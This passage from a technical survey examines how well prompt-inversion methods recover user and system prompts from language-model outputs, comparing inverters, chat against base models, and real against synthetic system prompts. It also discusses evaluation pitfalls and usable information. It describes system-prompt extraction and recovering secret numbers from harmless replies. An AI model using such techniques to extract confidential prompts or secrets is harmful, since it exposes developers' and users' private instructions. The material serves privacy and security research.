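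The Copilot prompt contains a real case of this. It instructs the model to give its name as "GitHub Copilot" when asked, and to answer questions unrelated to software with a reminder that it is a programming assistant. The queries asked the model to describe itself but never raised an unrelated subject, and O2P recovered the name but not the rule about unrelated questions. The rule in the front-end developer's prompt about answering in the user's language could not show in the outputs either, because all the queries were in English.

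An outsider can trigger some conditions without knowing the prompt, for example by asking a question in Chinese or changing the subject to cooking. Several such queries might have exposed the two lost rules. An arbitrary keyword is much harder to find because the outsider would have to try possible words one by one.

In exact arithmetic, adding the instruction about "CHANGE" would almost surely alter the full next-token probabilities, even when the user asks about the Roman Empire. But an inverter would have to work out the second role from differences that may be extremely small, and none of the published tests includes a prompt of this kind.

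## Why do chat models and system prompts give back less?

Chat training makes little difference to what inverters recover from one next-token distribution, but it halves the share of prompts that O2P recovers exactly from sampled text. These are exact-match rates on Instructions-2M for the two versions of Llama 2 7B:

| What the inverter reads | Inverter | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full distribution | L2T, original test | 26.6% | 23.4% |
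| One full distribution | L2T, rerun for comparison with O2P | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| One compressed distribution | one-step PILS | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| Compressed distributions at 16 steps | PILS | 44.7% | 40.5% |
| Compressed distributions at 32 steps | PILS trained on 16 steps | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| 64 sampled replies | O2P | 41.0% | 21.1% |

In the three tests with one distribution, the base model is ahead by 2 or 3 points, and no gap is more than 1.5 times its standard error. O2P's gap of 20 points is almost ten times its standard error, even though O2P was given longer replies from the chat model. Base models also often repeat their context when asked, so how much the text reveals depends partly on the question.

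### Paraphrase, lost information or a harder code

Nazir and colleagues attribute the gap to repetition, which is common in base models but which chat training discourages. O2P's other scores fit this explanation. Its token F1 is 83.8 for the base model and 79.5 for the chat model, and its cosine similarity is 96.7 for both. The prompts recovered from the chat model therefore contain nearly as many of the right words, but their wording is exactly right less often.

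For example, one of the printed prompts asks, "How has the rise of streaming services impacted the music industry?" Llama 2 Chat answers that this rise "has had a significant impact on the music industry". Someone who saw only the reply could just as easily conclude that the user asked what impact streaming has had. PILS, which used the next-token probabilities, recovered the question exactly.

Repetition is a weaker explanation for the PILS results. Going from one step to 16 raised the exact-match rate by 17.7 points on the base model and 16.2 points on the chat model. If later steps helped mainly because the model repeats its prompt, the base model should have gained much more. Even when a model paraphrases the prompt, its distributions may still give the original wording a fairly high probability. PILS's much larger training set may also matter, because an inverter trained on more examples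 can better predict which question usually leads to a given paraphrase.

A small test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that part of O2P's gap comes from the inverter itself. They gave a general-purpose model two worked examples, and its guesses scored higher for the chat model than for the base model, with a BLEU of 25.9 against 23.5 and a token F1 of 61.2 against 53.6. The standard errors imply that the test used only about 50 prompts, but it gave no sign that chat replies were harder for this model to invert.

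Another possibility is that chat training removes information about the prompt from the distribution. If the training consists of gradient steps that the injectivity proof covers, it can't do this in exact arithmetic, but it could make the differences between prompts too small to use. The similar scores from one distribution are evidence against a large loss on familiar prompts.

For a single distribution, the best-supported explanation is that chat training makes the prompt harder to recover but doesn't remove it. On unfamiliar prompts, one-step PILS did much worse with the chat model than with the base model. Its exact-match rate fell from 9.1% to 3.2% on Alpaca Code and from 4.1% to 1.5% on Anthropic HH. But the L2T variant optimised for Llama 2 Chat reached 8.2% on Alpaca Code and 6.6% on Anthropic HH with the chat model, close to the 10.5% and 6.3% that Morris and colleagues reported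 for the base model. Both inverters used the first distribution of the same chat model, so it must have contained much of the information that PILS missed.

### Newer chat models

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024, gave back less than Llama 2 7B Chat on all three test sets. The table shows exact-match rates for PILS when it had trained on 16 steps and read 32:

| Test set | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
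|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 45.4% | 32.6% |
| Alpaca Code | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic HH | 9.9% | 5.1% |

Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 is harder to invert because it had more thorough training in safety and instruction-following. But they trained the Llama 3 inverter for 50 rounds and the Llama 2 inverter for 100, which could account for some or all of the difference. The two models also differ in vocabulary and original training data. They report no results for the base version of Llama 3.1, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from chat training.

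Results for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025, show the opposite. Suhail and colleagues also trained a PTP inverter for the base version, which scored 40.6 BLEU on ShareGPT prompts, compared with 63.1 for the chat version's inverter. The gap is more than three standard errors. They conclude that instruction tuning seems to make inversion easier.

The test was small, but the result is plausible because the chat version often restates the question, while a base model may write something only loosely related. PILS also did better on the chat version of Llama 2 for coding requests once it could read 32 steps. Chat training thus seems to replace exact copies of the prompt in the generated text with paraphrases or refusals, but also to keep the model on the prompt's subject. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the prompts and on how readily the base model copies.

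Reasoning models might reveal more, because the intermediate steps they write out can restate the question. No published study appears to measure how much of a prompt's wording can be recovered from these steps. In the closest work, *Answering the Wrong Question*, Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026) studied when a model should decline to answer. They had each of four models reconstruct the user's question from its own reasoning alone, and the model was to abstain if the reconstruction differed too much from the real question.

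The newest of the four was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. Across nine sets of questions, the method chose correctly between answering and abstaining 76% of the time for this model, compared with 65% for the best rival method. The reconstructions must often have kept the question's meaning, or the method would have rejected many correct answers. But abstention accuracy doesn't measure how many of the original words were recovered. Among tests that do score the wording of whole user prompts, the newest target model is Qwen3-0.6B.

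### Real and synthetic system prompts

System prompts are much harder to recover than the short user prompts in Instructions-2M, where PILS reached a BLEU of 79.4 on Llama 2 Chat. Researchers have tested inverters on two collections of real system prompts. Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts contains 153 prompts that tell a model to play a particular role. The other, here called Store, contains 79 English system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. The researchers set aside 50 prompts from each collection for fine-tuning, which left 103 from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts and 29 from Store for testing.

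| Inverter | Target model | Fine-tuned on 50 prompts | Store, BLEU | Store, token F1 | Awesome, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2P | GPT-3.5 | no | 6.4 | 37.6 | 28.8 |
| O2P | Llama 2 Chat | no | 6.3 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| PILS | Llama 2 Chat | no | 10.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| O2P | GPT-3.5 | yes | 5.6 | 36.3 | 47.9 |
| PILS | Llama 2 Chat | yes | 16.4 | 43.7 | 50.7 |

On Awesome, O2P had a BLEU of 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 2.7 for Llama 2 Chat before fine-tuning, while PILS had 7.7. Fine-tuning raised O2P's score for GPT-3.5 to 14.7. There are so few Store prompts that the rise in PILS's BLEU from 10.8 to 16.4 could be chance, but its gain of almost 10 points in token F1 is less likely to be.

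PILS used very little output from the target model. Nazir and colleagues sent the model one message, "Who are you?", and recorded the distributions for 64 tokens of the reply. O2P, by comparison, used 64 short items from four queries.

O2P did far better on synthetic system prompts, with a BLEU of 36.8 and a token F1 of 73.8 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 wrote these prompts from the names and descriptions of real applications, always under the same instruction to write around 200 tokens beginning with "GPT Description:". Zhang and colleagues trained O2P on 25,000 of these prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. An inverter trained on that many prompts in GPT-3.5's style can predict much of a new one from the application's name and purpose.

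Even synthetic system prompts are harder to recover than user prompts. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, Inv²A scored 24.3 BLEU on synthetic system prompts and 35.6 on user prompts, excluding ArXiv Math, while O2P scored 21.3 and 28.6 respectively. Both inverters received eight replies for each system prompt but only one for each user prompt, so a shortage of text can't explain the lower scores. Ye and colleagues attribute them to system prompts being long and specifying many things, such as the model's role, tone and field of knowledge.

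For the more recent GPT-4o, Li and colleagues report that O2P had a BLEU of only 0.19 on 150 varied system prompts. They also report that another method recovered less as prompts became longer and more structured, or when the service showed only the final answer without the reasoning.

### What the length test measures

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length by having GPT-3.5 write synthetic system prompts of different lengths. They ran the same O2P inverter, trained on prompts of about 200 tokens, on all of them. They did not calculate the last column, which is explained below.

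| Average prompt length | Average length of the recovered prompt | BLEU | Token F1 | BLEU adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 tokens | 173 tokens | 24.7 | 67.8 | 40 |
| 192 tokens | 182 tokens | 36.7 | 74.5 | 39 |
| 277 tokens | 191 tokens | 26.6 | 70.0 | 42 |
| 433 tokens | 204 tokens | 14.0 | 61.8 | 43 |

BLEU is highest at the length used in training and falls on both sides of it. The second column suggests why. While the original prompts become four times as long, the recovered ones grow only from 173 to 204 tokens. BLEU penalises a recovery that is too short. If the original has $r$ tokens and the recovery has a smaller number $c$, the score is multiplied by

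$$e^{\,1-r/c}$$

For the longest prompts this factor is $e^{1-433/204}\approx 0.33$, so the length penalty alone removes two thirds of the score. For the shortest prompts, the recovered text is too long. At most 108 of its 173 tokens can match the original, which limits the score to about 62% of what it could otherwise be.

The last column gives each BLEU score divided by the relevant factor. The adjustment is rough, because it uses average lengths and because a longer original offers more chances for an accidental match, but all four values are close to 40. O2P's output was about equally accurate at every length, and the differences in BLEU come mostly from its tendency to write around 200 tokens. It could not have written 433, since its limit was 256. The test therefore provides little evidence that a long system prompt leaves a weaker trace in the replies, but it does show that an inverter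 has to be trained for the prompt lengths it will be used on.

### Unfamiliar style and training against disclosure

Length within this range also can't explain the low scores on real system prompts. At 433 tokens, O2P had a BLEU of 14.0 on synthetic prompts, more than twice its score on Store and almost seven times its score on Awesome. Some Store prompts may be much longer than 433 tokens, but that wouldn't explain the poor results on prompts that simply assign a role.

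Style better explains the low scores on Awesome. Fine-tuning on 50 examples multiplied O2P's BLEU by seven, although GPT-3.5's replies to the test queries stayed the same. Some of this gain may come from wording shared across the collection, which an inverter can add without any information about the individual prompt. GPT-4o judged 77% of the recovered prompts likely to produce outputs similar to the original's before fine-tuning, but 55% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues consider these judgments noisy because GPT-4o sometimes rejects prompts that are nearly the same.

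O2P gained nothing from fine-tuning on Store. The Store prompts come from many developers and serve many purposes, so 50 examples may be too few, as with ShareGPT. PILS did improve on both collections, even though Nazir and colleagues changed only the attention layers of its encoder and not the decoder, which writes the prompt.

Another explanation, from Nazir and colleagues, is that developers train chat models not to reveal their system prompts. This could lower recovery in general, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between real and synthetic prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the same GPT-3.5 model, four queries and inverter for both, and BLEU ranged from 2.1 to 36.8. Training against disclosure would have affected all of these prompts, unless the real ones triggered it more often, for example by telling the model to keep them secret.

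Recovery varies with the target model even when the prompts are the same. Zhang and colleagues applied their GPT-3.5 inverter to other models' replies without retraining it, again with synthetic system prompts. BLEU was 36.7 for Mixtral 8x22B, 30.6 for Llama 3 70B, 20.2 for GPT-4 and 12.6 for Qwen1.5 110B. GPT-4 may disclose less about its instructions than Mixtral does, or its writing may be less like GPT-3.5's. A direct test of the disclosure explanation would place the same text once in the system prompt and once in the user's message, and compare how much an inverter recovers from each.

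### Instructions that the queries leave unused

A system prompt can contain many instructions that have no visible effect on a particular reply. The extreme case is a rule that applies only when a keyword appears. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the effect of a system prompt depends on the question. They collected 288,000 replies from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus to questions from eight standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, they wrote an original system prompt, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated prompt from the same field.

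The researchers converted the replies into embeddings and calculated how much of the variation in their similarity was associated with the choice of system prompt. This share averaged 24.4%. It was 42.9% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where a prompt can affect how the model sets out its working. It was 1.7% for MMLU, a general knowledge test in which most questions have one standard answer.

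Choosing the right questions improved detection even on MMLU. Chen and colleagues selected the questions on which the original and unrelated prompts led to the most different replies, which raised their detection score from 0.878 to 0.980. The score is how often a reply under the paraphrased prompt ranked as closer to the original than a reply under the unrelated prompt did, and guessing would give 0.5.

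Chen and colleagues found that 25 questions were enough to detect a known prompt reliably. Detecting a known prompt is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, and a paraphrase counts as a success in their test, but the results still show how much an inverter can lose by choosing its queries poorly. PILS had only the answer to "Who are you?", which brings out the role that a system prompt assigns but gives the model little occasion to follow its other rules.

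## Does a failed reconstruction mean the information is missing?

A recovered prompt can lack a word because the output contains too little information about it, or because the inverter failed to use information that was there. Recovery rates don't distinguish between these cases. They also include words that the inverter filled in correctly from its training data, even if the output contained no evidence of them. A recovery rate can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much information about the prompt the output contains.

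Some information is missing from the output. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" can both lead to the reply "2", and no inverter could work out from that reply which sum the user typed. Under Suhail and colleagues' definition, recovering either sum would count as a success, because both lead to the observed text. Most failures are harder to interpret, since nobody knows in advance what a perfect inverter would have found.

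### Different inverters on the same output

One way to find out is to keep the outputs fixed and change the inverter. Morris and colleagues trained L2T inverters of three sizes on distributions from the smallest GPT-2, using one million prompts of up to 16 tokens and the same number of training steps each time:

| Parameters in the inverter | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 38.5 | 60.1 |
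| 220 million | 44.5 | 65.4 |
| 738 million | 47.8 | 67.5 |

The gain from smallest to largest is about four times its standard error. All the inverters received the same distributions, so the smallest had not recovered as much as those distributions allow. The main L2T experiments used the 220-million-parameter version, and the researchers did not try an inverter larger than those in the table or estimate an upper bound. Nazir and colleagues also think PILS could do better with a larger inverter or a wider adapter.

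Changing the size of the target model made almost no difference. With the 60-million-parameter inverter, BLEU was 38.5 for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, 38.4 with 355 million, 39.4 with 774 million and 39.2 with 1.6 billion. Morris and colleagues infer that the distributions contain similar amounts of information, even though the models do very different amounts of processing. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that extra layers make inversion harder. But the small inverter may have limited the scores in all four cases, and a better one might have shown a difference.

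The same pattern appears with other kinds of output. When Ye and colleagues gave replies and four worked examples to Llama 2, its reconstructions had a BLEU score of 1.3, compared with 35.2 for the complete Inv²A method. From hidden states, a quick version of Słowikowski and Majewski's gradient search recovered about 35% of web-text prompts exactly, while their most thorough version recovered 97.5%. Where the standard search made its first mistake, the right token was usually near the top of its candidate list.

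Asking a model directly for part of its prompt can fail completely even when the information is in its output. Fairoze and colleagues asked eight commercial models for the secret number in their system prompts, using five different requests and four different numbers. All 160 attempts failed, but the researchers' decoders recovered every two-digit number from the harmless replies of two of these models.

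### Search against a trained inverter

The largest gap between two methods comes from Skapars and colleagues, who tested SODA and a trained inverter on 10,000 random strings of one to ten tokens. The target model was TinyStories-33M. These are the exact-match rates:

| Method | One full distribution | 25 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 79.5% | 3.6% |
| Best of the four older search methods | 19.7% | 1.7% |
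| Trained inverter | 3.9% | 0.5% |

SODA's result shows that a distribution contains more information about a random prompt than the inverter's 3.9% suggests. The distributions were the same for both methods, but the comparison is uneven. SODA uses the target model's weights and can take up to 100,000 steps for each prompt, while the inverter was a 60-million-parameter T5 that had to learn from 400,000 random strings, in which no wording is more likely than any other.

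In the test by Skapars and colleagues with prompts of up to three tokens, most failures to recover the prompt from 50 tokens of text seem to be failures of the search. SODA recovered only 16.5% of the prompts, and for the other 83.5% it found no prompt that reproduced the reply. None of the prompts it accepted were wrong. With 25 tokens of text, 15% of the accepted prompts were wrong, and with one token almost all were. For very short prompts to this small model, a long greedy reply may therefore identify the prompt almost as reliably as a distribution does, though recovering the prompt from it is much harder.

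SODA succeeds more often on natural prompts (87.6% for Reddit comments and 95.7% for children's stories) than on random strings. Prior knowledge of what people write can't explain much of this difference, because the standard version has no preference for natural wording. Adding such a preference raised the rates for natural prompts only to 88.7% and 98.1%, and lowered the rate for random strings to 75.3%.

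### When a failed search is evidence

On larger models, SODA's success falls steeply as prompts get longer, but parameter count is a poor predictor of how steeply. SODA recovered 92.2% of five-token random prompts and 32.9% of seven-token ones from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. From Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has a third as many, it recovered 67.4% and 11.1%. GPT-2 XL was about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small. Skapars and colleagues conclude that prompt length and vocabulary size matter more than parameter count. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as GPT-2's.

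The output has enough room to hold the prompt, so lack of capacity can't explain the decline. Ten tokens from Qwen's vocabulary carry at most 172 bits, while the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state of Qwen-2.5-3B can hold 32,768 bits at 16-bit precision. Yet SODA recovered none of the 1,000 ten-token prompts from that model. More searching helps. Using 100 parallel searches from different starting points, the researchers recovered some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens from TinyStories-33M, though they give only examples and no success rate.

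SODA's successes are much easier to interpret than its failures, because in the tests with full logits, a perfect match never led to a wrong prompt. When the true prompt was one to five tokens long and SODA searched for a different length in that range, it found no false matches. These tests used short random strings. They don't cover long natural prompts that differ in one minor word, which might produce distributions too similar for SODA to distinguish.

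Skapars and colleagues suggest using SODA to check whether a model produced an output that someone attributes to it. SODA finds 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps. If it finds none for a disputed output, they conclude with 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced it. But the confidence should also depend on how likely such a prompt was before the search. A failed search lowers a prior probability of 50% to 9%, but lowers one of 90% only to 47%.

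A failed reconstruction is good evidence that the information is missing only if the method usually succeeds when the information is present. SODA meets that condition for three-token prompts to TinyStories-33M, given full logits. Nobody knows how often L2T, O2P and PILS succeed when the information is present, because finding out would require an independent measure of what their inputs contain.

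### Words that the output never conveyed

Recovery rates can also overstate how much of a prompt survives in the output. A trained inverter learns which prompts are common as well as how outputs depend on prompts, so it can guess details that the output doesn't contain. For example, L2T's reconstruction of the Steinbeck question named Salinger's novel and gave that novel's correct year of publication. This guess was easy to notice because it was wrong, but a correct guess would count as a recovery.

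The closest evidence on the size of this effect comes from three text inverters that Skapars and colleagues trained in the same way on different prompts. Each received 25 tokens of text from TinyStories-33M. The table gives exact-match rates:

| Trained on | Random strings | Reddit comments | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Reddit comments | 0.3% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
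| Children's stories | 0.2% | 9.9% | 29.4% |

In the last column, all three inverters worked from replies to the same kind of prompt, but their success ranged from 1.5% to 29.4%. Training on stories could have helped in two ways. The inverter may have learned how TinyStories-33M continues a story, which would let it extract more from the reply. It may also have learned how stories usually begin. An inverter that always wrote "Once upon a time, there was a little" would match every excerpt with that opening, and the researchers cut its answers to the true length. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

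The same doubt applies to the comparison between L2T inverters of different sizes. A larger T5 is probably better at predicting ordinary prompts even without a distribution, so some of its 9-point lead in BLEU may come from better guesses. This objection doesn't apply to SODA's advantage on random strings.

### An inverter without the right output

A control experiment could measure how much an inverter gets right by guessing. In one version, researchers would train an inverter on the same prompts for the same time but give it a blank input. With greedy decoding, it would write the same prompt every time, so its exact-match rate would be close to zero on a varied test set. Its BLEU and token F1 would measure how much one typical prompt overlaps with the others.

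In the other version, researchers would give an inverter the output for a different prompt and score its answer against the original prompt. The answers would keep their usual length and style. This version needs no new training, because anyone with a list of recovered prompts can shuffle them and recalculate the scores.

The poker example from the first section shows how such a test might turn out. L2T's recovery, "What are the rules of a standard Texas hold'em poker tournament?", had a token F1 of 82 and a BLEU of 53 against the true prompt. The same recovery still has a token F1 of 48 against another prompt from the same printed list, "What are the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation?", because five tokens match: "What", "are", "the", "of" and the question mark. BLEU falls to zero because no run of four tokens matches. This is only one pair, and the two questions are similar,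 so the average token F1 against a wrong prompt would probably be lower over a whole test set.

No published inversion study appears to have run either version. The L2T results contain a rough substitute for the blank input. In the test with shortened lists, an inverter that received only the largest probability scored 4.6 BLEU and 17.3 token F1, compared with 38.5 and 60.1 with the full distribution. If that inverter was mostly guessing, a fixed guess explains little of L2T's BLEU but more than a quarter of its token F1. The comparison doesn't account for guesses that depend on the output, such as the stock wording an inverter adds once it has identified the topic.

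Ye and colleagues came closest to running the test with a mismatched output. They took GPT-2's replies to 2,000 prompts, replaced or rearranged some of the words, and measured the probability GPT-2 gave the original prompt after each altered reply. That probability fell sharply, so the details of the reply mattered. But the altered replies still belonged to the right prompts, and GPT-2 had not been trained to recover prompts from replies.

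This problem gets more attention in neighbouring fields. *SpliTEE* (2026), which tests a system that adds noise to protect prompts, reports an attack with 12.7% token precision and 20.7% recall. The paper warns that these figures need not mean real reconstruction, because unrelated prompts share tokens. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), a study of how confidential numbers leak through prompts, includes an attacker that relies only on prior knowledge. In two of the test conditions, this attacker did better than two language-model attackers that answered directly from the prompts. Without the comparison, the language models' correct answers could have looked like evidence of a leak.

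Another solution is to use random content, because it is then easy to calculate how often guessing succeeds. Guessing gets 10% of the digits right in the secret numbers that Fairoze and colleagues planted, and it gets almost none of SODA's random strings right.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for both problems. It counts only the information that a given class of predictors can extract from the output, and it subtracts what they could have predicted without it.

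Let $S$ be the prompt, $O$ the output and $\mathcal V$ the class of predictors, for example all the inverters one can make by changing the weights of T5-base. After seeing the output, a predictor $f$ gives the true prompt the probability $f[O](S)$. The remaining uncertainty is the average number of bits that the best predictor in the class still lacks:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid O)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[O](S)\big]$$

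The same formula with a blank input, written $\varnothing$, gives the uncertainty before seeing anything. Usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(O\to S)=H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid O)$$

The blank input is the first control described above. If the class contains every possible function, the result equals the ordinary mutual information $I$ from the second section. For a real class, it is usually smaller. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models qualify as such a class if training can change all their weights. T5 inverters therefore fit the definition.

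An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works for one prompt:

| What the predictor receives | Probability it gives the true prompt | Bits still missing | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | – |
| The distribution, with little training | 1 in 4,096 | 12 | 8 bits |
| The text of a reply | 1 in 256 | 8 | 12 bits |
| The distribution, with the weights and unlimited time | 1 | 0 | 20 bits |

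Stock wording adds little to this measure. A predictor that sees no output would give "What are the" a fairly high probability at the start of a question, so recovering those words saves only a few bits. Recovering "sit-and-go" would save many more. BLEU and token F1 weight all these tokens equally.

Usable information also gives a fairer comparison between inverters of different sizes. Xu and colleagues prove that a larger class cannot increase uncertainty, either with or without the output, but usable information is the difference between the two uncertainties, so it can rise or fall. Morris and colleagues would also have needed the 738-million-parameter inverter's score with a blank input to find out whether it extracted more information from GPT-2's distributions.

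The average usable information can't be negative, because the definition requires that predictors be able to ignore the output. But the value for a single prompt can be, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains. For example, if L2T gave "Steinbeck" a lower probability after reading the distribution than it would have given with no input, the usable information about that name would be negative.

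### How text can beat a distribution

In exact arithmetic, one next-token distribution almost surely determines the prompt, so replies can't add information. Yet O2P recovered 41.0% of base Llama 2's prompts from 64 replies, while L2T recovered 28.5% from one distribution. These findings are compatible if the distribution contains more information in total but T5 can extract more from the replies.

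Xu and colleagues compare this kind of situation to an encrypted message. The message contains everything about the sender's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing. Decrypting it makes the plans readable without adding information. Similarly, when the target model generates a reply, it turns part of the information in its internal state into ordinary English, which T5 can already process. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

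The ranking depends on the class of predictors. SODA, which uses the model's weights, recovered far more from a distribution than from text. The ranking also depends on training. The definition refers to the best predictor in a class, and a small training set may not be enough to find it. This may be why L2T did worse than O2P in the small-data test by Ye and colleagues. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from limited data. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the class.

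*Data Checklist* also describes a conditional version of the measure, which would suit the missing comparison between PILS and a text-only inverter. Researchers would calculate the uncertainty about the prompt that remains when the inverter has only the greedy reply, then subtract what remains when it also has the probabilities behind that reply. The difference, in bits per prompt, would measure how much the probabilities add for that class of inverter.
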